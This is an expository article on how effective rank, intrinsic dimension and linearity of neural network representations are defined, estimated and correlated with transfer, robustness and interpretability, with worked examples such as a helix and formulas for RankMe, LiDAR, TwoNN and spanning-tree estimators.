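# Linearity, intrinsic dimension and effective rank of neural representations, and what they predict

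## What do dimension, rank and linearity mean for a network's internal representations?

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers in the new list are the layer's activations, and the full list for one input is that input's representation at that layer. A list of 384 numbers is also a point in a space with 384 axes, so the representations of ten thousand inputs form a cloud of ten thousand points with some shape.

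Researchers have mostly studied three properties of that shape. Effective rank counts the straight directions along which the cloud spreads. Intrinsic dimension counts the coordinates needed to locate a point within the cloud, which may be curved. Linearity concerns whether a concept, such as gender in a text or position in an image, corresponds to one straight direction (a concept direction). Researchers hope these properties predict how useful a network will be on a new task, how well it will handle changed inputs, and how easily people can understand its workings, but the evidence on each of these predictions conflicts.

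The first of two running examples is an image encoder, a network that takes a picture and returns a vector that other programs can use for sorting or searching. *IDEST* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) studies 33 pretrained vision models, including the small version of Meta's DINOv2, which has about 22 million weights and returns 384 numbers per image. Its training was self-supervised, meaning that it used unlabelled images and a task built from the images themselves, such as producing matching outputs for two views of one picture.

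A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and has a vector for every token at every layer. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) represents each text by the last token's vector at the last layer. The model predicts the next token directly from this vector, and only the last token's vector can depend on the whole text.

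The representation matrix has one row for each input, containing that input's vector. Running 10,000 images through the small DINOv2 model gives a matrix with 10,000 rows and 384 columns. Subtracting each column's average centers the rows around the origin. The variance of a column measures how widely its values spread, and the covariance of two columns measures how far they rise and fall together. The covariance matrix is the 384-by-384 table of these variances and covariances.

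The columns are usually correlated, so the original axes are a poor guide to the cloud's shape. The principal components are a rotated set of axes that describe it better. The first points in the direction of greatest variance, and each later one points in the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The variances along these axes are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. If all 384 eigenvalues are equal, the cloud spreads equally in every direction, but if three of them account for nearly all the variance, it is almost flat in the other 381 directions. Effective rank summarizes the eigenvalues as one number, here between 1 and 384.

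Eigenvalues measure variance only along straight directions, but the points may lie on a curved manifold, a set that looks flat from close up, like the surface of the Earth. That surface extends in three directions, but latitude and longitude are enough to specify a place on it, so its intrinsic dimension is two. The variances alone don't determine this number, so researchers estimate it, usually from the distances between points.

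### A helix in three dimensions

Mordacq and colleagues use a helix to separate effective rank from intrinsic dimension, and it separates linearity from both as well.

On a helix of radius 1 with ten turns, the point at angle $t$ has coordinates $(\cos t, \sin t, ht)$. The three coordinates have equal variance when $h$ is set so that the total height is about 2.45.

One number, $t$, fixes a point on the curve, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. The variance is spread almost evenly over three directions, so the effective rank is 2.99. Dividing the third coordinate, the height, by $h$ gives $t$, so position along the curve is a linear function of height alone. The other two coordinates repeatedly trace a circle, and the best linear function of them accounts for less than 1% of the variation in $t$.

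Stretching the helix to ten times its original height lowers the effective rank to about 1.1, because one direction then holds nearly all the variance. Flattening it instead to a hundredth of its original height gives an effective rank of about 2. In both cases the intrinsic dimension is still 1, and position is still an exact linear function of height. But in the flattened helix, the coordinate that carries position holds only one part in twenty thousand of the variance, so a little noise would obscure it. A direction can therefore be important to a task while adding almost nothing to the effective rank.

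Such curves appear in real language models. To break lines at a fixed width, a model must track how many characters the current line has. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines 150 average vectors for different character counts and finds that six principal components capture 95% of their variance. The vectors form a twisting curve within those six components, and it looks like a helix in the first three. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar curve in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. As the character count grows, two components rotate and a third rises almost steadily.

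Other representations match the textbook curve less closely. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) fits models' representations of numbers with a more elaborate helix, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and presents evidence that models use it to add. On three of five other arithmetic tasks, principal components did better than the helix, so the helix probably misses some of the structure.

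### Transfer, robustness and interpretability

Transfer is performance on a task or dataset other than the one used for training. The usual test is a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the frozen network's representations. A nearest-neighbour test needs no training and gives each test image the label of the most similar training image. Fine-tuning continues to train the network on the new task, which takes much more computation.

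These tests can give different results. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) compared 260 vision models. One of its measures, which captures how tightly representations crowd together, correlated at −0.18 with linear-probe accuracy on the image dataset CIFAR-100 and at −0.53 with nearest-neighbour accuracy for the same models and images.

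Robustness is how well a network performs when its inputs change. In a natural shift, the new inputs are real but come from a different collection. For example, the small DINOv2 model classifies 80.4% of images correctly on ImageNet, the standard photograph benchmark, and 70.4% on ImageNet-v2, a later test set for the same categories. Corruption is damage such as blur or noise. An adversarial perturbation is a small change computed to cause an error. For language models, Li and colleagues compare held-out examples from the fine-tuning dataset with examples from a related dataset that may differ in task, style or complexity.

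Interpretability is harder to score and covers several activities. Reading out means recovering a concept from a representation, often with a linear probe. Decomposing means splitting a representation into parts that people can name. In the character-count study, for example, ten learned features, with two or three active at a time, closely reproduce all 150 vectors. Steering means changing the representation, for instance by adding a concept direction, and observing whether the output changes as expected. Deleting directions is a related test. In the Llama study, removing the three components that held the character-count curve sharply increased line-breaking errors, while removing three random directions had little or no effect.

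Predicting these outcomes can take fewer labels and less time than measuring them directly. Effective rank and intrinsic dimension need no labels, although finding a concept direction usually takes some labelled examples of the concept. For the small DINOv2, Mordacq and colleagues needed 1.8 minutes to estimate intrinsic dimension on ImageNet and 65.8 minutes to train a linear probe. The time saved matters to anyone choosing among hundreds of public models.

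Representation geometry might also help explain why large networks generalise, if it differs between networks that memorise and networks that generalise. Classical theory bounds a model's error on new data by its capacity to fit arbitrary patterns, but large networks have so much capacity that the bounds are often too loose to be useful. These networks still generalise when trained on real labels, even though they can memorise random ones.

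### Correlations, and two ways they mislead

Most of the evidence consists of correlations across models. The ordinary (Pearson) coefficient measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Rank correlation uses only their order, which is what matters to someone picking the best model from a list. Spearman's rho is the Pearson coefficient computed on each value's place in the ordering. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs on which the two orderings agree minus the share on which they disagree, so a tau of 0.6 means agreement on four pairs in five. Both rank coefficients run from −1 to 1.

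Model size may drive both effective rank and accuracy. Larger models tend to be more accurate, and their representations often have more dimensions, which allows a higher effective rank. Partial correlation is the standard way to control for model size. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, predicts both geometry and accuracy from the logarithm of the number of weights, then correlates the parts that model size doesn't explain.

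The result depends on which variables the analysis holds fixed and how. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026) relates accuracy to the number of phase transitions during the training of ResNets, a family of image networks that comes in several depths. On CIFAR-100, the partial correlation was −0.687 with depth entered as a number and −0.259 with each architecture treated as its own category. The second correlation is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the analysis could easily have missed a real effect because the number of transitions differed greatly between architectures and varied little within each one.

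**Models from the same family are not independent data points.** *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses "family" for models that share central parts of their training recipe. Yadav's 52 image classifiers come from 13 families, so they may carry far less information than 52 unrelated models would. To account for this, Arputharaj and colleagues group similar models and resample whole groups at random 1,000 times to see how much the correlation varies.

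Pooling model families can also hide a relationship. In the same study, effective rank had a correlation of only 0.24 with linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 across all models, but between 0.60 and 0.90 within each of four architecture classes. Differences in training settings can make comparisons misleading too. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small language models and measured the effective rank of the weights that turn the final representation into scores for the next token. They found that batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) strongly affected this rank and could also affect performance. They recommend comparing geometry only between models with matched training settings.

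**Measurements from the checkpoints of one training run tend to change together over time.** A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network partway through training. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) reports rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.95 between a measure of spread and scores in mathematics and coding, across 30 checkpoints from one run of the language model Olmo-7B. But a model's scores generally improve over training, so anything that changes steadily in one direction will correlate with them. In a DINO run that Mordacq and colleagues tracked, intrinsic dimension fell while effective rank and accuracy both rose. That run alone is not enough to tell which of the two matters, or whether either does.

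Removing the time trend gives a fairer test. In *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) followed 90 fine-tuning runs of language models. They measured how much individual training examples differ in how they would change the weights, and correlated this with the gap between training and validation accuracy. The average correlation within runs was 0.841. It fell to 0.468 after they removed a quadratic time trend and to 0.435 with a logarithmic one, but stayed positive in 82 and 79 of the 90 runs, respectively. They also counted each run, rather than each checkpoint, as one replicate, and by that standard the 30 Olmo checkpoints are a single observation.

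## How is effective rank computed from activations?

"Effective rank" refers to several formulas, and each leaves some choices to the researcher, so two studies can report different values for the same model and images. Researchers usually collect the activations, decide whether to center them, find the singular values, turn these into shares of a total, and summarize the shares as one number.

Yadav's procedure for image classifiers has the typical first three steps. It passes 2,000 images through the network, centers each layer's representation matrix, and computes the matrix's singular value decomposition. This gives the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, one for each principal component. For a centered matrix with $N$ rows, the covariance eigenvalues are $\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2/(N-1)$, so each singular value is proportional to the standard deviation along its component.

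The ordinary rank of a matrix is its number of nonzero singular values. It says little about activations, because noise and rounding errors make almost every singular value slightly positive. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a continuous substitute for use in signal processing:

$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

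The shares $p_k$ add up to 1, like probabilities, and the exponent is their Shannon entropy, which is largest when all the shares are equal. If $k$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is $k$. It lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. Roy and Vetterli's example has four variables in a ring, each with correlation $\rho$ to its two neighbors and $\rho^2$ to the variable opposite. When $\rho$ is 0.9, the correlation matrix still has rank 4, but its effective rank is only 1.49 because the variables mostly rise and fall together.

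This definition works for any matrix, which is one source of the confusion. The singular values of the representation matrix behave like standard deviations, while those of the covariance matrix are variances. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) uses the representation matrix, and *Why all roads don't lead to Rome* (2025), a study of the human visual cortex, uses the covariance eigenvalues. Both cite Roy and Vetterli and call the result effective rank.

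The participation ratio avoids logarithms:

$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

It also equals $k$ when $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. According to *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025), when its value is $d$, the $d$ largest principal components typically hold 70–80% of the variance. Yadav calls the same formula "effective dimension". The stable rank, a simpler related measure, is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue.

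### One spectrum, several answers

Suppose the covariance eigenvalues are 4, 2, 1 and 1. Their shares of the total are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which have an entropy of 1.213, so the effective rank is $e^{1.213} = 3.36$. The singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, 2, 1.41, 1 and 1. Because these are more even, they give a higher effective rank of 3.83. The participation ratio is $8^2/(16+4+1+1) = 2.91$, and the stable rank is $8/4 = 2$.

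| Formula | Eigenvalues 4, 2, 1, 1 | Ten equal eigenvalues | Half the variance in one direction, the rest spread equally over 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of singular values | 3.83 | 10 | 89 |
| Entropy of eigenvalues | 3.36 | 10 | 20 |
| Participation ratio | 2.91 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Stable rank | 2 | 10 | 2 |

For any spectrum, the effective rank never increases down the table, because the lower formulas give more weight to the largest directions. The choice of formula can also change which of two representations has the higher effective rank. The spectrum in the last column has a higher effective rank than the one with ten equal eigenvalues by either entropy formula, but a much lower one by the participation ratio.

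Another approach measures how quickly the eigenvalues fall. α-ReQ assumes that they follow a power law, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, and estimates $\alpha$ as the downward slope of a line fitted to $\log \lambda_i$ against $\log i$. A larger $\alpha$ means a steeper fall and fewer effective dimensions. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) describes representations with a small $\alpha$, typically up to 1, as dense and those with a large $\alpha$ as sparse.

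The estimate depends on which eigenvalues the line is fitted to. In the example above, a fit to all four gives $\alpha = 1.08$, and a fit to the first three gives 1.23. Arputharaj and colleagues start at the tenth eigenvalue and stop at 90% of the representation's width. The visual cortex study also starts at the tenth but stops near the hundredth, and it gives the later eigenvalues less weight. According to statistical work cited in *Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* (2023), this way of estimating a power law is inaccurate. Some papers, including *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), fit the line to singular values instead of eigenvalues, which halves the slope.

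Many spectra aren't close to a power law. In models with about 1,000 dimensions, Arputharaj and colleagues found spectra that were nearly flat for most of their length and then dropped sharply. Garrido and colleagues found that a power law fitted healthy representations well but failed after dimensional collapse, a training failure in which the vectors occupy only a few of the available directions. Collapse is one of the main things these metrics are supposed to detect, so this is a serious weakness of α-ReQ.

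### RankMe and LiDAR

Many self-supervised methods attach a small extra network, the projector, to the encoder during training and discard it afterwards. Researchers often call its outputs embeddings, to distinguish them from the encoder's representations. RankMe is the singular-value version of effective rank, computed on the uncentered embeddings of 25,600 training images. It changes the formula only by adding a tiny constant to each singular value's share of the total, for numerical stability. Garrido and colleagues recommend it only for comparing runs of the same training method, such as runs with different learning rates.

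RankMe counts every direction that has variance, whether or not it carries useful information. Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) argue in *LiDAR* that RankMe is therefore easy to inflate, because many training methods deliberately spread embeddings out to prevent collapse. Their alternative discounts directions that don't help distinguish one image from another. It borrows from linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for finding the directions that best separate labelled classes.

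LiDAR has no labels, so it treats each image as its own class. For each of $n$ images, it generates $q$ altered views with the same procedure that the model's training used. SimCLR, for example, crops and recolors images, while I-JEPA hides parts of them. The covariance of the $n$ class averages, $\Sigma_b$, measures how much different images differ. A second matrix, $\Sigma_w$, measures how much views of the same image differ, with a small constant added to its diagonal so that it has an inverse. LiDAR is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues of

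$$\Sigma_{\text{LiDAR}} = \Sigma_w^{-1/2}\, \Sigma_b\, \Sigma_w^{-1/2}$$

If embeddings have two directions, each with a variance of 4 between images, their ordinary effective rank is 2. If views of the same image have a variance of 0.1 along the first direction and 4 along the second, the second direction separates images poorly, since two views of one image differ as much along it as two images do. LiDAR's eigenvalues are then $4/0.1 = 40$ and $4/4 = 1$, which gives an effective rank of 1.12.

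A drawback of LiDAR is that it requires knowledge of the pretraining task. Someone who downloads a model without its training recipe can't generate the right views, and models trained with different kinds of views are hard to compare. LiDAR also takes more computation than RankMe. For an I-JEPA model, Thilak and colleagues needed 97 seconds to extract features from 50,000 views (1,000 images with 50 views each), against 11 seconds for the 10,000 images they used for RankMe. Reducing the number of views per image, $q$, to 10 still gave close to 99% of the final value. Reducing the number of images, $n$, is riskier because LiDAR can't exceed $n$, so they recommend making $n$ larger than the number of entries in each vector.

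### Choices that change the result

**Sample size matters less above about 10,000 inputs, at least for RankMe at common widths.** With 10,000 images, Garrido and colleagues obtained more than 95% of the final value for 2,048-dimensional embeddings, and Thilak and colleagues obtained more than 99% for I-JEPA's 768-dimensional vectors. Thilak and colleagues also compared 10,000 with 25,600 samples when testing whether RankMe predicts linear-probe accuracy. Kendall's tau changed from 0.5830 to 0.5829 for I-JEPA models and from 0.2238 to 0.2216 for data2vec models, and selecting models by RankMe gave the same choices at both sample sizes.

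Smaller samples can bias the result considerably. For the participation ratio, Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule. When all of a layer's activations are available, it reduces to

$$\frac{1}{\text{measured ratio}} \approx \frac{1}{\text{number of inputs}} + \frac{1}{\text{true ratio}}$$

The rule assumes large samples and dimensions, and vectors of similar length. With 2,000 inputs, as in Yadav's study, a true ratio of 100 would be measured as about 95, and a true ratio of 1,000 as about 667. A small sample therefore also shrinks the measured differences between models.

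The bias arises because the usual formula includes products of an input with itself. Chun and colleagues' corrected estimator averages only over products of different inputs. They tested it on Meta's language model Llama 3 with 483 sentences in each of nine languages, using the last token's vector of 4,096 numbers. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected ratio was far too low at every layer. It still showed the same overall pattern, rising towards the middle of the network and then falling, so the choice of layer also matters.

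Noise biases the participation ratio upwards. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), each row of the matrix is a token's average vector over a limited number of contexts. The noise left after averaging adds roughly equal variance in every direction, which pushes the ratio towards the full width of the representation. Variation between contexts differed by a factor of 700 across training runs, so the bias could distort comparisons between runs. The paper therefore splits the contexts into two halves and computes the ratio from the covariance between the halves, where independent noise tends to cancel out.

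Centering can matter even more. Suppose the center of the cloud with eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1 is 10 units from the origin along its first principal component. Without centering, the first eigenvalue rises from 4 to 104. The participation ratio falls from 2.91 to 1.08 and the singular-value effective rank from 3.83 to 2.31, although the cloud's shape hasn't changed. A few dominant dimensions can also lower both measures, and centering doesn't fix this if their values vary widely between inputs. Kulkarni and colleagues cite evidence that such "rogue dimensions" dominate some measures of directional spread in language models.

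A network may also produce many vectors for one input, and researchers have to reduce, or "pool," them to one. Vision transformers produce a vector for each patch of an image and usually one for an extra "CLS" token that summarizes the whole. Arputharaj and colleagues use the CLS vector for transformers but average over image positions for convolutional networks, so the networks they compare differ in pooling as well as architecture. In Batra and colleagues' study of 25 text models, the best layer for a task was an early one in 61% of runs that averaged the token vectors and a late one in 67% of runs that used the CLS token. A rank measured with one kind of pooling may therefore be a poor guide to a task that uses another.

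The original RankMe uses the projector's outputs, but public model releases usually leave the projector out. Arputharaj and colleagues therefore apply the formula to the encoder's outputs, so their values aren't comparable with the original ones. The projector can also raise the rank above the encoder's width. When Garrido and colleagues trained models on iNaturalist, a dataset of plant and animal photographs, the encoder had 2,048 outputs and the projector had 8,192. Some RankMe values exceeded 2,048 because a nonlinear projector can bend its inputs into additional dimensions, just as a line bent into a helix spans three dimensions. Garrido and colleagues capped these values at 2,048.

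Dividing effective rank by width offsets the advantage of wider representations when the eigenvalues are nearly equal, but Arputharaj and colleagues' simulations show that the corrected value still falls with width when the eigenvalues decay steadily. Entropy-based rank also depends on the images used. In Garrido and colleagues' experiments, it fell by about half when they moved from ImageNet to other datasets, while the number of singular values above a small threshold hardly changed.

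The same formula can be applied to a weight matrix, but the result describes the network's parameters instead of its response to a set of inputs. Kulkarni and colleagues warn against treating the two as interchangeable. In their language models, the effective ranks of the final representations were substantially higher than those of the output weights and varied less between models.

### What leaves effective rank unchanged

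Roy and Vetterli prove that rotating the representations or multiplying them all by the same nonzero number leaves the effective rank unchanged. These operations also leave the participation ratio and $\alpha$ unchanged. Rescaling individual directions changes the values. In the example with eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1, dividing each principal component by its standard deviation makes all four variances equal, and every formula in the table then gives 4.

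This rescaling adds no information, since a linear probe without a penalty on large weights could undo it exactly and make the same predictions. Thilak and colleagues similarly object to all metrics based on the covariance spectrum alone, because a simple linear map can change that spectrum arbitrarily. LiDAR largely avoids this problem. Any invertible linear map changes the variation between images and within images together, so LiDAR's eigenvalues stay the same apart from the effect of its small added constant.

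Scale can still matter in practice. Batra and colleagues point out that a probe needs large weights to use a direction with little variance, and that these weights can amplify noise when training data is limited. A more even spectrum can therefore make more directions usable, though they may not contain anything relevant to the task.

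## How is intrinsic dimension estimated, and do the estimates measure it?

A helix and a solid ball both have an effective rank of about 3. Most estimators of intrinsic dimension instead use the distances between points, which follow different patterns in the two shapes.

The usual definition concerns how much of the data lies close to a given point. Let $\mu(B(x,r))$ be the probability that a random input's representation lands within distance $r$ of the point $x$. On a curve, halving a small radius halves this probability. On a surface it leaves a quarter, and in $d$ dimensions it leaves $1/2^d$. The probability is therefore roughly proportional to $r^d$, and the pointwise dimension is the exponent in the limit of tiny radii:

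$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}$$

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that the estimators most common in neural network research all target this quantity.

The pointwise dimension is a property of the distribution that produced the data. A finite dataset has no intrinsic dimension of its own, because a single curve can always pass through all of its points (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*). Every estimate therefore depends on assumptions about what lies between the samples.

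Aghajanyan and colleagues studied the intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning, which is the smallest number of adjustable values that lets fine-tuning reach a chosen share of its full performance. This is a property of the network's parameter space, so it is different from the intrinsic dimension of the network's representations.

### Estimates from the nearest neighbours

Levina and Bickel introduced the maximum-likelihood estimator in 2004. It assumes that the points near $x$ lie on a flat patch, scattered independently and with constant density. Let $T_i$ be the distance from $x$ to its $i$-th nearest neighbour. Once the distance $T_k$ is known, the $k-1$ closer neighbours are equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of that radius. Each of them lies within a fraction $u$ of the distance $T_k$ with probability $u^d$, which corresponds to a density of $d\,u^{d-1}$. For the observed fractions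 $u_i = T_i/T_k$, the log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

$$(k-1)\log d + (d-1)\sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \log u_i$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives the estimate:

$$\hat d(x) = \frac{k-1}{\log(T_k/T_1) + \log(T_k/T_2) + \dots + \log(T_k/T_{k-1})}$$

The estimate is high when the neighbours are all at similar distances, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface.

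The researcher has to choose $k$, the number of nearest neighbours used at each point. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) treats $k$ as a spatial scale, since a small $k$ covers only a point's immediate surroundings and a larger one covers a wider region. The researcher also has to combine the estimates from different points. Levina and Bickel averaged them, but MacKay and Ghahramani later showed that maximizing the likelihood gives their harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal). According to Binnie and colleagues, using the harmonic mean helps considerably when $k$ is small.

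TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, uses only the two nearest neighbours. The ratio of their distances, $\mu = T_2/T_1$, exceeds any value $m \ge 1$ with probability $m^{-d}$. The density of the points cancels out of this formula, so it needs to be constant only as far as the second neighbour. For $N$ points, the maximum-likelihood version of the estimate is

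$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \mu_i}$$

Suppose four points have ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.05 and 1.3. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 0.095, 0.182, 0.049 and 0.262, which add up to 0.589, so the estimate is $4/0.589$, or about 6.8. Separate estimates from each point are 10.5, 5.5, 20.5 and 3.8. The combined estimate of 6.8 is their harmonic mean, while their ordinary average is 10.1.

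Four points are far too few for a precise estimate. If the ratios are independent, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96/\sqrt{N}$ of the estimate, which is 98% for four points and 2% for 10,000.

Facco and colleagues themselves estimate $d$ by fitting a line. They sort the ratios, let $F$ be the share of points whose ratio is at most $\mu$, and plot $-\log(1-F)$ against $\log \mu$. In theory, the plotted points lie on a line through the origin with slope $d$. In the example, the largest ratio has $F = 1$, which makes $-\log(1-F)$ infinite, so it has to be left out. The other three give a slope of 7.4. Facco and colleagues discard the largest 10% of ratios because a few outliers can tilt the line. For 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, discarding them changed the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16.

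Noise is a particular problem for a local method like TwoNN. It usually spreads points a little in every direction, so if a point's two nearest neighbours are closer to it than the size of the noise, TwoNN counts the noisy directions too. Facco and colleagues therefore repeat the estimate on smaller random subsets, where neighbours are farther apart, and look for a range of subset sizes over which it stays constant. They tested this on 50,000 points from a plane with slight noise in 20 directions. The estimate levelled off at 2 for subsets of about 1,000 points and rose for larger subsets.

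Gride, from Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, reaches larger scales without discarding data. It compares more distant neighbours, typically the $2k$-th with the $k$-th. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) derives the distribution of this ratio from two volumes: the ball that reaches to the $k$-th neighbour and the shell between the $k$-th and the $2k$-th. If $\mu$ is now the ratio of the two distances, the shell's volume divided by the ball's is $\mu^d - 1$, and the density of the points cancels again. The result is

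$$p(\mu \mid d) = \frac{d\,(\mu^d-1)^{k-1}}{B(k,k)\,\mu^{(2k-1)d+1}}$$

where $B(k,k)$ is a constant that depends only on $k$. With $k=1$ this is the TwoNN distribution. For larger $k$ there is no simple formula for the best $d$, but the likelihood has a single peak, which a computer can find quickly.

Doimo tested Gride, and TwoNN on progressively smaller subsets, using 20,000 points from a noisy spiral in the plane. The estimates were about 2 when the distance between neighbours was less than the standard deviation of the noise, and about 1 when it was more than ten times the standard deviation. Gride's estimate was closer to 1 than to 2 from a distance of about three standard deviations, while TwoNN's was still closer to 2 at about four.

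### Estimates from a spanning tree

In their comparison of 33 vision models, Mordacq and colleagues estimate intrinsic dimension from the length of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of straight segments that connects all the points. With $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, the typical gap between neighbours is proportional to $n^{-1/d}$. The tree has $n-1$ segments, so its total length is roughly proportional to $n \cdot n^{-1/d} = n^{(d-1)/d}$.

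On a surface, for example, quadrupling the number of points halves the distance between neighboring points and doubles the length of the tree. On a curve, adding points hardly changes the length, because the tree already runs from one end to the other.

To estimate $d$, Mordacq and colleagues build trees on random subsets of increasing size and fit a line to the logarithm of the length against the logarithm of $n$. If the slope is $m$, then

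$$\hat d = \frac{1}{1-m}$$

The slope is 1/2 for the surface, which gives a dimension of 2, and 0 for the curve, which gives a dimension of 1. The method doesn't need constant density around each point. According to a theorem by Costa and Hero, the length grows at this rate for independent samples from any bounded density on a compact manifold.

High dimensions are harder to estimate because their slopes are nearly equal. In 20 dimensions the slope is 0.95, but measuring it as 0.96 would give an estimate of 25, and 0.94 would give 16.7. Binnie and colleagues warn that if the measured slope is too high by more than $1/d$, the estimate can become negative.

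### Known failures

The estimators do well on many simple datasets. One standard test uses 698 pictures of a face, each with 4,096 pixels, that vary in three ways: horizontal pose, vertical pose and light direction. Doimo estimated their intrinsic dimension at about 3.5 with both TwoNN and Gride. The estimators are inaccurate on some simulated datasets whose dimension is known.

| Data | True dimension | Estimator | Estimate | Source |
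|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolled-up sheet, 2,500 points | 2 | TwoNN | 2.01 | Facco and colleagues |
| Cube with opposite faces joined, 2,500 points | 14 | TwoNN | 13.91 | Facco and colleagues |
| Square, 32,000 points | 2 | Gride, neighbours 1 and 2 | 1.97 | Doimo |
| Cube with ordinary edges, 32,000 points | 50 | Gride, neighbours 1 and 2 | 34 | Doimo |
| The same cube | 50 | Gride, neighbours 16 and 32 | 30 | Doimo |

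The underestimate grows with the true dimension. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points from solid balls of increasing dimension, with 20 datasets for each dimension. As the true dimension rose, the estimates from TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood method fell further below it, whichever number of neighbours they used. The number of columns in the representation matrix had little effect. When data with a true dimension of 50 were placed in higher-dimensional spaces, the estimates barely changed.

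One reason is that a point near the edge of the data has no neighbours on one side, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly with distance than $r^d$. The outer tenth of a disc's radius contains 19% of its area, but in a 50-dimensional ball the outer tenth contains 99.5% of the volume, so almost every point is near the edge. More data would reduce the problem by bringing neighbours closer, but halving the distances in 50 dimensions takes $2^{50}$ (about a quadrillion) times as many points.

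*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) therefore treats its TwoNN estimates as lower bounds. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it doesn't always hold. Binnie and colleagues often found overestimates for data sampled from the set of rotations in $n$-dimensional space. Facco and colleagues reported overestimates for cubes with ordinary edges, which conflicts with Doimo's results.

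Confidence intervals don't reveal these errors, because they assume that the model of the data is correct. On two-dimensional uniform data, Gride with $k=256$ estimated the dimension as 1.930, with an interval of ±0.001. Larger neighbourhoods narrow the interval but are more likely to reach an edge, which can make the estimate less accurate.

The neighbour methods can also fail in one dimension. Mordacq and colleagues placed up to 200 points at equal intervals along a helix. Almost every point had two neighbours at nearly the same distance, one on each side, so the ratio of those distances approached 1, its logarithm approached 0, and the TwoNN estimate went to infinity. The maximum-likelihood estimate didn't settle at 1 either. For an evenly spaced straight line and $k=20$, its formula gives 1.2. The spanning-tree method recovered the correct dimension because the tree's length is close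 to the helix's however many points there are.

The example matters for self-supervised models, even though real representations are not this regular. Mordacq and colleagues note that training these models makes the positions of different inputs depend on one another, which violates the independence that TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood method assume.

The evidence that spanning trees cope better with noise is mixed. Mordacq and colleagues cite theory and experiments to argue that they are stable, but Binnie and colleagues found that a closely related method that uses the same trees tended to overestimate the dimension of noisy data.

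### Estimates rise where the true dimension cannot

In 2019, Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to the layers of image classifiers and found that the estimates rose in the early layers and fell towards the output. Others have since found an early rise in many vision and language models, and some interpret such patterns as the emergence of abstract features.

The rise in estimated dimension seems to be learned. Doimo followed a 152-layer ResNet through training, using 90,000 ImageNet images. In the untrained network, the estimate dropped from 45 to 18 after the first convolution. The hump formed within roughly the first 13 of 90 passes through the training data, and further training slowly lowered the estimates near the output. The largest version of Image GPT, a model that generates pictures pixel by pixel, developed two humps.

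Schulte and Rügamer show that these curves can't track the true dimension. Their argument applies to any layer that is Lipschitz, meaning it never multiplies the distance between two inputs by more than some fixed number $L$. Points within $r$ of $x$ then land within $Lr$ of the output for $x$, so the ball of radius $Lr$ around the output contains at least as much probability as the ball of radius $r$ around $x$. As $r$ shrinks to zero, the factor $L$ doesn't affect the exponent, so the pointwise dimension of the output is at most that of the input.

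Linear and convolutional layers, common activation functions, pooling and normalization meet this condition. Standard self-attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens, meets it when the inputs are bounded. The theorem does not cover some operations with sudden jumps, such as keeping only the top-scoring options.

The estimates still rise in the early layers. Schulte and Rügamer reproduced the rise in several image classifiers, using 500 images from each of seven ImageNet categories. It remained when they analysed each category separately, so a mixture of categories with different dimensions doesn't explain it. They also found a rise in three language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, when they applied Gride to the last token's vector at each layer for 10,000 Wikipedia-based prompts.

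The theorem rules out a consistent bias wherever the estimates rise and the true dimension can't. Researchers have often accepted that the estimates are too low but assumed that their rises and falls are informative, which would be reasonable if the bias were consistent.

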